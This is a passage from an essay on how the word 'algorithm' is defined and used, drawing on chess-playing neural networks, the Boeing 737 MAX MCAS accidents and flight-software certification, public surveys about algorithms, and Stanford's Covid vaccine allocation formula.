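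A time limit is harder to treat as an exact instruction. "Run 800 simulations and play the most visited move" is exact, but if the instruction is "Search for one minute", a faster computer will run more simulations and may choose a different move. In one published game, the search considered a pawn move, c6, but eventually settled on another, d5. The clock therefore has to count as an input, along with the position and the weights.

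DeepMind's researchers say they applied "the same algorithm" to chess, shogi and Go, although they trained a separate network for each game. NIST would presumably have listed each network as a separate algorithm.

### Chess with no programmed search

AlphaZero plays much worse without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament among programs in which AlphaZero had a rating of 2470 with 400 simulations a move, but only 1777 when it played its network's most probable move. On the usual rating scale, a gap that large predicts a score of about 98 per cent for the stronger player.

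They also built a player that never searches. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to reproduce the estimates. Their program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and plays the one with the best predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 in the tournament, where the version of Stockfish used to produce its training data reached 2711. It could not have memorised its answers, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

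A network could play this well by recognising patterns on the board, or its training could have produced something like look-ahead inside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead using only the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that works much like AlphaZero. The network calculates in 15 successive layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

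The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network only recognises patterns, h4 should have no special importance while it chooses the first move.

The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the board, then copied the numbers for one square at a time from the altered run into the original. Copying the numbers for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) at the tenth layer lowered the odds of the right first move much more than copying those for most other squares. On average, the drop was enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent.

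They also found one component that often passes information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. They set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough that it would cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. They then trained a small program to predict White's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a program trained on a network with random weights.

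This is strong evidence, though only for difficult puzzles the network had already solved. Jenner and his colleagues followed a single line of play in their tests, so they could not show that the network compares several, and they did not describe exactly how the look-ahead works. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and signs that the network also evaluates alternative lines. Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

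Later work showed that the network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the numbers after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the calculation had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. On these puzzles, the tests that Jenner's team had used still detected look-ahead, but the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and to miss 129 that it had previously solved.

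A newer Leela network has a similar weakness. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate at once. The network gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the checkmating move's probability rose to 91.7 per cent. They trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

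### Followed or merely described?

Nobody disputes that the network follows one procedure, a series of multiplications and additions that ends in a probability for each move. The claim that it looks ahead is an interpretation of that arithmetic. Jenner and his colleagues found where the network stores information about a later move, and when they interfered with that information, the first move became less likely, as the look-ahead account predicts. A sceptic might compare Leela to a falling stone, which moves as an equation predicts without calculating anything, but no part of the stone stores an intermediate result of the equation.

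The account is still not an algorithm that anyone could write down and follow by hand. In Seiller's terms, researchers have found a few arrows of a diagram and do not know the rest. Sandmann's results also limit what the account can predict. A clerk might work out a sum correctly and then write down a different answer because it looks safer, and somebody who knew only the procedure for the sum would fail to predict that answer. For now, the evidence shows at most that part of Leela's network carries out some form of look-ahead in some positions, so it is a mistake to call look-ahead the algorithm that the whole network follows.

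### What each view gives up

The textbook view can include a chess search with a fixed depth or a fixed number of simulations, because none of Knuth's five criteria requires the right move. His output criterion requires the result to have a specified relation to the inputs, but that relation can be "the move with the highest score" instead of "the best move". A trained network that plays without searching is harder to include, because the only exact specification available is often "whatever these weights produce". The textbook view would have to accept a specification that nobody could state without the program.

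Correctness was never a requirement in the mathematical view either. Gurevich's postulates cover AlphaZero if the random draws and the clock lie outside the algorithm, so he gives up the idea that an algorithm is self-contained. Seiller adds the test that an algorithm should have a short description. Unless researchers find one for Leela's network, that test would have to be dropped for the network to count as an algorithm.

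People who take the system view can count the clock, the computers and the 5,000 specialised chips that produced AlphaZero's practice games as part of the algorithm. But they can't say that one algorithm runs on different machines, because AlphaZero on faster hardware would be a different system. That might suit somebody reporting on a match, but programmers need to be able to say they moved the same algorithm to a better computer.

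The effects view sets no condition on the procedure, so proof is no longer the test of whether a program is good enough. Instead, someone has to count how often the program is wrong and find out who is harmed. A mistake in chess loses a game, but a mistake in sentencing, one of Rebelsky's examples, can mean years in prison. Proving that the program calculates its score correctly would not help the defendant if the score is a bad one.

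## Flight systems: must an algorithm stop, and where does it end?

*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) lists flight systems, facial recognition and game playing as areas where algorithms have become a matter for public debate. Flight systems are the hardest of the three to fit the textbook view, because Knuth requires an algorithm to end. A chess program finishes once it plays its move, but the software that holds an airliner's nose steady has no such end point, because the air keeps disturbing the aircraft.

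### A loop that holds the nose up

Suppose an autopilot is set to hold the nose 5 degrees above the horizon and the sensor reads 3 degrees, an error of 2 degrees. The software multiplies the error by a fixed number, called the gain, to decide how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. With a gain of 0.5, it moves the elevator 1 degree. If each degree of elevator movement tilts the nose at 4 degrees a second and the loop runs 20 times a second, then by the next pass the nose has risen 0.2 degrees and the error is 1.8 degrees.

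| Pass | Pitch | Error | Elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00° | 2.00° | 1.00° |
| 2 | 3.20° | 1.80° | 0.90° |
| 3 | 3.38° | 1.62° | 0.81° |
| 21 | 4.76° | 0.24° | 0.12° |

Each pass removes a tenth of the remaining error. If a gust then pushes the nose down, the error grows and the next pass starts correcting it.

A single pass through the loop meets all five of Knuth's criteria. It takes a pitch reading and a target, follows exact steps that anyone could do on paper, produces an elevator angle, and ends. The loop itself has no final result, so for Knuth it is only a computational method.

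One could make the loop finite by imposing a limit on it. In a companion paper, *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) point out that an aircraft flies for a limited number of hours and that a computer could recompute its outputs every millisecond. For an aircraft that flew for 100,000 hours, the loop would end after 360 billion passes. But the last elevator angle would not be the answer the computation was run to find, because the passengers needed all the earlier angles too.

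Engineers' definitions differ on whether the loop is an algorithm. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* gives two from the IEEE, a professional society of engineers. The first requires a solution "in a finite number of steps", which excludes the loop, but the second allows "any sequence of operations for performing a specific task", which includes it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary requires a finite sequence of instructions for calculating outputs from inputs, and a note adds that when the inputs and outputs vary continuously, the algorithm comes from the mathematical relationship between them. A control engineer could therefore call "half the error" the algorithm, though Haigh would call it a formula.

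The interactive accounts accommodate the loop more easily. Gurevich does not require an algorithm to end, and he can treat each sensor reading as an answer from outside the algorithm. Nobody could supply the readings in advance, because each one depends on how the aircraft responded to the previous correction. Bergstra and Burgess similarly define an algorithm as a stepwise method that people can write down as a finite sequence of instructions. A machine may repeat the instructions, with no limit known beforehand.

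Whether the nose settles also depends on how often the computer runs the instructions. Suppose it runs the same steps with the same gain, but only once every 1.5 seconds. The elevator moves 1 degree and the nose turns at 4 degrees a second until the next pass, so the nose rises 6 degrees, to 9 degrees above the horizon. The error is now 4 degrees in the other direction. The next correction drops the nose by 12 degrees, to 3 below the horizon, and the error is 8 degrees. The error doubles on every pass, although each pass still qualifies as an algorithm by Knuth's test.

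Flight engineers need each pass through the control loop to finish by a deadline, which is stricter than Knuth's requirement that an algorithm stop after a finite number of steps. They also cannot judge the loop without knowing how the aircraft responds, and that response is outside the algorithm in the textbook view.

### What certification checks

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. Its publisher, RTCA, dates the current version to 2011 in *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way for manufacturers to show that their software complies with the rules. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, developers should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level.

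The level sets how much checking a component needs. It depends on how much harm a failure could do, so nobody has to decide whether the component is an algorithm or artificial intelligence. People who hold the effects view recommend something similar for other systems. One drawback is that somebody has to predict the harm correctly.

The checks compare software with its requirements. If the requirement for the pitch loop is "elevator angle equals half the error", a tester can feed in an error of 2 and confirm that 1 comes out. If the requirement also says to run the loop every 1.5 seconds, software that does so will pass, even though the aircraft will be uncontrollable. Bergstra and Burgess worry that the standard's emphasis on testing can distract engineers from whether the requirements are good. The argument for trusting the standard is partly implicit, and NASA researchers made it explicit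 in a report for the FAA.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual conditions, such as an approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) reports that Boeing tried changing the aircraft's shape but found no effective way to solve the problem. According to the FAA (2022), Boeing met the rules by adding software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, which makes the column feel heavier to a pilot who is pulling back.

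The original MCAS acted when the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Once triggered, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. The total movement depended on speed and angle of attack and could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took just over nine seconds.

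MCAS repeated its commands because of its reset rule. A pilot could override it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but when the pilot let go, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by the same amount, regardless of how far earlier commands had moved it. If each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot undoes 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of place after four rounds, although no single command exceeded 2.5.

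Each activation ended, as each pass of the pitch loop does, but nothing limited the number of activations. *Correctness by Construction* (Ladkin, 2020) quotes a message from Dewi Daniels, a co-author of DO-178C, who thinks the engineers considered only a single activation. An engineer who checks only one pass of a loop can easily miss the effect of repeating it.

### Two flights

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that was off by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain repeatedly brought it back up, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control, and about a minute later the crew lost control of the aircraft. All 189 people on board died.

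On 10 March 2019, the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to disagree shortly after take-off, by more than 59 degrees. The first activation lasted nine seconds and left the stabiliser at 2.1 on a scale where level flight is about 5 and 0 is fully nose-down. After a second activation, the crew switched off the electric trim, as the official procedure told them to. They then had to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel, but at that speed the force of the air made the wheel impossible to move. Hampton and Daniels think the crew then switched the electric trim back on, which allowed MCAS to act once more. The crew could not recover, and 157 people died. (SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four activations in all.)

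The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later because satellite data and wreckage pointed to a common cause. The agency did not need to know which part of the system was at fault before acting.

### The algorithm or the specification?

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said that MCAS had met the company's design, safety and certification criteria, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing boss again defends 737 MAX software design*. Daniels saw no evidence that the software had failed its requirements, but he thought that "those requirements specified unsafe behaviour".

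Bergstra and Burgess place the fault in the algorithm. They inferred that Boeing blamed the design of the MCAS algorithm, not its implementation in code, because the company had announced that it would upgrade MCAS and leave the airframe unchanged. Their description and Daniels's both fit the same rule, which made MCAS act again after the pilot released the switch. Daniels calls the rule a requirement because the programmers received it as an instruction, while Bergstra and Burgess call it part of the algorithm because it is a step in a method.

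In the earlier example, where someone wanted a least common multiple but asked for a greatest common divisor, the request was clearly distinct from the procedure. Here the request already contained the steps. The more closely a requirement describes what the software should do from moment to moment, the less sense it makes to say that the algorithm was right and the specification wrong.

A requirement can also be broad or detailed. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". That can be true even if Daniels is right, because software can satisfy a detailed requirement about trim commands and still fail a broad one about how the aircraft should handle. Bergstra and Burgess suspected this kind of mismatch between levels. Whether an algorithm worked depends on the requirement it is judged against, and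 people who chose different requirements gave opposite answers about MCAS.

### The sensor or the pilots?

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian investigators' report listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. The apparent remedy is to use both sensors, and Bergstra and Burgess show that there is more than one way to do so. If each sensor is defective one time in 100, independently of the other, and a defective sensor reads above the threshold one time in five, the chances of an error on their simplified assumptions are as follows.

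| When MCAS acts | False alarm | Missed high angle |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125 |
| Both sensors read high | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 63 |
| Either sensor reads high | 1 in 250 | 1 in 15,625 |

Which rule is best depends on the purpose of MCAS. If it exists to prevent stalls, it should act when either sensor reads high, because missing a high angle could be fatal. If it exists only to make the control column feel right, false alarms are the greater danger, and it should act only when both sensors read high. Boeing said it was for the column's feel, though many commentators took it for an anti-stall system. The two authors thought the engineers themselves might have been unsure.

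The revised MCAS compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it leaves the pilot enough control to fly with the column alone. European and Canadian regulators asked for a third source of readings because two conflicting readings are not enough to identify the faulty sensor.

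The safety assessment had relied on pilots to deal with a failure. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. But in a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "Major" because MCAS could move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees at high speed. Hampton and Daniels explain that, for that class, the software needs only level C checks and the failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day reaches that total in 25 days, so the permitted failure rate is reasonable only if crews can handle the failure easily. Bergstra and Burgess, who had only public sources, put the software at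 level B, which is stricter. Boeing later let MCAS move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, where it considered the hazards less serious, and did no further simulator tests of them.

The bad sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stall warning, which shakes the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made recommendations about this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB announcement that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected.

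Unlike MCAS, the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work as Boeing intended. Every 737 MAX should have had it, but a supplier's mistake made it depend on an optional display, and it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed.

Some evidence supported the assumption about pilots. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same problem, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. After the first accident, the FAA took this to show that an average crew could cope without knowing about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then they could not turn the trim wheel.

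None of the four suspected causes is enough by itself. A false reading would have done much less harm if MCAS had moved the stabiliser only once, by 0.6 degrees, and the repetition would have mattered less with two sensors or a crew that knew what was happening. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

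The repetition is good evidence for the system view because it depended on the pilot. MCAS reset when the pilot released a switch, so a description of the software alone could not explain what happened. Gurevich could still treat the pilot as part of the algorithm's environment, provided that somebody also worked out what the pilot was likely to do. Boeing's assessment did include a pilot, but it assumed that the pilot would react within three seconds and would have to do so only once.

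### Rules worked out in advance

MCAS calculated its commands in flight. Designers can instead work out the right response to every situation beforehand and store the responses in a table for the aircraft to look up. Suppose a collision-warning system can tell a pilot to climb, which adds 100 feet every five seconds, while the other aircraft stays level. Passing with a vertical gap of under 200 feet is dangerous, and an unnecessary climb is a nuisance.

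The designers' computer works backwards from the moment of passing, as in the game with the sticks. With five seconds left, the pilot should climb if the gap is 100 feet, but it is too late if there is no gap. With ten seconds left, the pilot must climb at once if there is no gap, but can still wait if the gap is 100 feet.

| Height gap now | 10 seconds left | 5 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Climb | Too late |
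| 100 feet | Wait | Climb |
| 200 feet or more | Wait | Wait |

On the textbook view, the backward calculation is an algorithm and the table is its result. Looking up an entry is a second, much shorter algorithm, and the table is only data. The table resembles a trained model in that a long calculation on the ground allows a short one in the air. But unlike a single weight in a large network, each entry has a plain meaning, so an inspector can check it or change it without affecting the others.

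Inspecting the two algorithms would not settle whether the system was safe. If the figure should have been 300 feet instead of 200, the computer will have filled in the table correctly, the aircraft will look up the right entry, and the pilot will still get the warning too late, because somebody chose the wrong number before either algorithm ran. An investigator who examined only the aircraft would find the bad entries but not the reason for them.

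### When the numbers change inside the computer

In late November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls of its A320 family depend on. The concern arose after an A320, reportedly on a JetBlue flight, pitched down without a command from the crew the month before. The European regulator issued an emergency directive about one unit, the Elevator Aileron Computer. The elevators could move by themselves and overstress the airframe, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). Airlines had to install new software, new hardware or both on the affected aircraft. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

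MCAS received a false number from a sensor, whereas in the Airbus case a correct number could become false inside the computer. The second kind of error can also occur when a computer runs Euclid's algorithm. The first division on 1071 and 462 leaves a remainder of 147, which the computer stores as 10010011. If radiation flips the second digit from the right, the computer now holds 145. It carries out the remaining steps correctly and returns 1 instead of 21. The algorithm, in the technical sense, and the program are both still sound, because the error occurred only in that run.

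Software can still protect against a flipped digit. A program could keep three copies of every remainder and use the value that at least two of them share, so that one flipped digit would do no harm. This is a different procedure from Euclid's, and it is useful only because real machines can corrupt the values they store. Whether an algorithm should allow for such failures depends on where it will run.

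The Airbus case also weakens an argument that Bergstra and Burgess make about Boeing. They suggest that people may consider the 737 MAX problem a software problem, "if only because" Boeing's solution was a software upgrade. But new software can protect an aircraft from solar radiation, even though radiation is not a software fault. The best part to change may be the cheapest or quickest one, whether or not it caused the problem.

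### Why hardly anyone said "algorithm"

News reports seldom call these systems algorithms or AI. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* calls MCAS a "computerized flight control system", and the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* calls it an "automated flight-control system". Kammel and Philip (2025) say the A320s needed a "software fix" in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) calls it a "software change" and puts the number of jets at about 6,000, more than half the global fleet.

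Bergstra and Burgess called MCAS an algorithm and suggested "flight control algorithm" as a public name for what engineers call flight laws. They thought the word "algorithm" was useful to the public because it lets people discuss software without claiming to know its details. But the name "MCAS" already let people do that. A reader could ask why MCAS had pushed the nose down, and who had approved it, without knowing about the reset rule. People may use "the algorithm" mainly when the thing they want to complain about has no name of its own.

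The public seems to use "algorithm" for systems that choose what people see or pass judgment on them, which is close to Hill's j-algorithm. MCAS responded to an aircraft's angle of attack, so it falls outside that usage. The technical sense doesn't explain the difference, since the elevator calculation is at least as clear an example of an algorithm as TikTok's ranking. Danger doesn't explain it either, because the two MAX accidents killed 346 people.

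The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, defines "algorithm" in the glossary for its report on certifying artificial intelligence. The entry gives a general definition, a set of rules for a sequence of operations, and a narrower one for machine learning, the procedure that trains a model. Under the narrower definition, a trained model on an aircraft would be the product of an algorithm. MCAS, which did not use machine learning, would be an algorithm only under the general definition.

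## What people understand by the word, and how it shifts blame

Most people come across the word "algorithm" in news about feeds, loans and job applications, which seldom defines it. Researchers have asked the public what the word means to them, and one team has tested whether it changes people's opinion of a system. The word's effect on opinion matters when something goes wrong, because the organisation responsible usually chooses what to call the system.

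### How many people know what an algorithm is

In May 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a survey showing that Germans knew little about algorithms and were uncomfortable with algorithms judging people. The foundation then surveyed the whole European Union. *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019) reports that 48 per cent of Europeans did not know what an algorithm was. Respondents were especially unlikely to know that organisations already used algorithms in lending, hiring and medical diagnosis, where a decision can do a lot of harm. When the researchers showed people in Britain a list of fields, 28 per cent could not pick out any that used algorithms, although every field on the list did.

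The 48 per cent is hard to interpret, because knowing the word is different from knowing about the systems. The foundation mostly uses "algorithm" in the system sense, as when it writes of algorithms that decide on loans and university admissions. Somebody who learned Euclid's algorithm at school may not know that banks use algorithms, and somebody who has argued with a bank for years about a computer's decision may never have learned the word.

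Seventy-four per cent of Europeans wanted stricter controls on the use of algorithms in decisions. Even if that included everybody who knew what an algorithm was, at least 22 per cent of Europeans wanted stricter controls without knowing what one was.

People can judge which decisions to leave to computers without defining an algorithm. Many respondents were happy for spell-checkers and route planners to work alone, but a clear majority wanted people to make or at least share decisions about jobs, banking and medical care. They were sorting decisions by what was at stake, much as the effects view recommends. The right to a second opinion, one of the most popular safeguards in the survey, doesn't need a definition either. Another popular safeguard would require organisations to say when a computer had made a decision. Its drafters would need a definition, and they would face the same problem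 as New York's task force.

Attitudes differed between countries. In France 21 per cent found algorithms "scary", compared with 3 per cent in Poland. Across the EU, 46 per cent saw more benefits than problems and 20 per cent saw more problems than benefits, but Poland was the only large country where most people saw more benefits. These figures predate the spread of chatbots, and some have probably changed since.

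### What people think the word means

More recently, Dreston, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum's *What Is an Algorithm?* asked 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States to describe in their own words what they associated with algorithms. People in both countries generally understood that an algorithm works automatically. The Americans wrote more about what algorithms are and do.

The researchers also counted the words people used. The American answers mentioned preferences 170 times and solutions 66 times, while the German answers mentioned preferences only 16 times and solutions 107 times. The German answers therefore sounded closer to a textbook definition, and the American ones closer to a description of people's own feeds. Words for a recipe or a set of instructions, the usual textbook comparison, appeared only 27 times across both countries. Word counts are a crude measure,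 though, because they cannot show whether someone who wrote "solution" thinks that an algorithm has to be exact, or that it has to stop.

Few people described themselves as having any influence over algorithms, and the Americans used even more passive language than the Germans. Yet a feed depends heavily on what its users click. In Seaver's example, a dating site user changed their own matches by acting on a mistaken theory. Social scientists who count users as part of the algorithm are therefore describing an influence that most users do not seem to notice.

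The answers were also less emotional than the public debate. Only about 4 per cent expressed positive feelings about algorithms, and about 4 per cent expressed negative ones. By contrast, 21 per cent of French people found algorithms scary, but that gap may come from the wording of the questions as much as from differences between the countries.

Children who have had lessons about algorithms can misunderstand them in a different way. In *Something that Happens Each Day*, Landman and Kohn (2024) studied short definitions by pupils aged 11 and 12 from a single school, with 58 left after removing blanks and copies. The pupils were at a two-day computer science event that offered a prize for the best explanation of what an algorithm is.

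Thirty-seven of the answers mentioned repetition, and 32 of those treated it as essential. One pupil defined an algorithm as "a continuously recurring event". Almost all of these pupils meant that somebody carries out the whole procedure again and again, not that the procedure contains a loop, like the repeated division in Euclid's method. No pupil said that an algorithm must end, and none mentioned inputs or outputs. Their descriptions were closer to an autopilot's control loop than to an algorithm in Knuth's sense.

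Landman and Kohn suspect that the pupils' misunderstanding came from the teaching. The tutors, mostly undergraduates, probably explained that an algorithm has the same steps every time, and used routines such as brushing one's teeth as examples. The pupils remembered that people brush their teeth every day and forgot about the fixed steps. Another possible reason is that the apps children use never seem to finish.

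Nine pupils seemed to think an algorithm can arise from habit. One described a lift that waits on the ground floor at seven every weekday morning, and wrote that because of this "an algorithm will form automatically". Somebody who believed this about a bank's software would have no reason to ask who designed it. But the pupils shared a school and some of their tutors, and they may have discussed their answers, so the misunderstanding could be local.

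Newer research often asks about artificial intelligence instead of algorithms. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over a year and identified 20 common metaphors for AI. During that year, people's perception of AI as human-like rose by 34 per cent and as warm by 41 per cent. These results may not apply to "algorithm", because people react differently to the two words even when both could refer to the same system.

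### Testing the word itself

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that changed only the name of the system. In the first, 397 people, mostly from Britain, each saw one of ten terms, with no description of the system or its purpose, and rated the system from 1 to 5 on several qualities. These are the average ratings for six of the terms.

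| Term | Familiar | Complex | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.34 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.51 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.66 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.68 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

"Algorithm" came near the middle on most ratings. People found it more familiar than "artificial intelligence", less human-like and slightly less capable, but not clearly less complex. The average complexity rating for "automated system" was about half a point lower. "Algorithm" might therefore be a convenient word for an organisation in trouble, because it sounds nearly as hard to understand as AI and less like somebody with intentions, but the experiment did not test this.

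The choice of term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar people found the system, but only 11 per cent in how complex they found it. It made no detectable difference when people rated, on a five-point scale, whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. No term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points. The task mattered far more, and people rated systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people think of every term as "not a human".

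The second experiment put the terms into two short stories from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system uses data on past breakdowns to assign a factory worker called Chris to check a piece of machinery. In the other, a system evaluates Chris's work in a call centre by analysing what he says to customers and his tone. Each of 622 people read one story, which used either one of six terms or "a manager". They rated from 1 to 7 how fair the situation was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision.

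| Who or what decides | Fair: call centre | Trust: call centre | Fair: factory | Trust: factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
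| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

In the call centre, people rated an algorithm about three-quarters of a point fairer than AI and trusted it about half a point more. In the factory, "algorithm" had one of the lowest trust ratings, and "sophisticated statistical model" fell from the top of the six terms to the bottom. So no term is reliably the most reassuring. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people think harder about the word when the idea of a machine doing the job already bothers them.

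The differences between the terms were also smaller than those between a human and a machine, or between one workplace and another. In the call-centre story, even the best-rated machine scored 1.75 points lower for fairness than a manager. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.6 points higher for fairness in the factory story than in the call-centre one. Each version of the story had only 40 to 48 readers. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the trust gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" in the call centre is about half a point either way, nearly as large as the gap itself. When the researchers measured fairness with seven questions instead of one, the choice of term made no detectable difference.

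The choice of word did affect whether an earlier result was replicated. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in a manager and in an algorithm in the factory story. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but when they called it an "algorithm", as Lee had, people trusted it significantly less than the manager. Two teams could therefore study the same system, describe it in different words, and publish conflicting conclusions without knowing why.

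These ratings reflect what comes to mind when people read a sentence or two about an imaginary system, so they do not show how people behave when a real system turns them down. The participants were volunteers on a paid research website, and all read the stories in English. Langer and colleagues also think the effect would probably shrink if people learned how a system worked or how often it was right.

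Nothing went wrong in either story, so the experiments cannot show whether the word shifts blame. A test would have to describe a mistake and compare how people judged the managers when it was attributed to "our algorithm", "our formula" or "our decision". Real cases give some idea of the answer, although nobody can rerun them with a different word.

### The formula that put young doctors last

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California received its first 5,000 doses of a Covid vaccine. It offered the vaccine to seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training, many of whom were treating Covid patients. On 18 December, the residents turned the hospital's planned celebration of the first vaccinations into a protest. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a manager, Tim Morrison, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly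 didn't work." One of the protesters shouted back, "Algorithms suck!"

The algorithm was a scoring formula. According to a diagram that MIT Technology Review obtained, it gave points for being under 25 or over 65. The score also depended on a person's type of job, how common Covid was in that job and department, and how many of the hospital's Covid tests came from people in that job. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) adds that residents apparently had no assigned location in the hospital. Most were also between 25 and 65, so they earned no points for age.

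A much simpler formula shows how such rules can go wrong. Suppose a hospital gives 10 points to anyone over 65 and adds the percentage of Covid tests in their department that were positive. A 68-year-old doctor who now sees patients only by video belongs to a department where 8 per cent of tests were positive, and scores 18. A 29-year-old resident works on several wards but has no department on file, so scores 0.

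If somebody enters the 12 per cent from the ward where the resident spends most of the week, the resident scores 12 and still comes second. If they also enter 0 for the doctor, who never goes there, the doctor's score falls to 10 and the resident goes first. The formula is the same each time, but the order depends on whether somebody enters figures for people's usual workplace or for the place where they are actually working.

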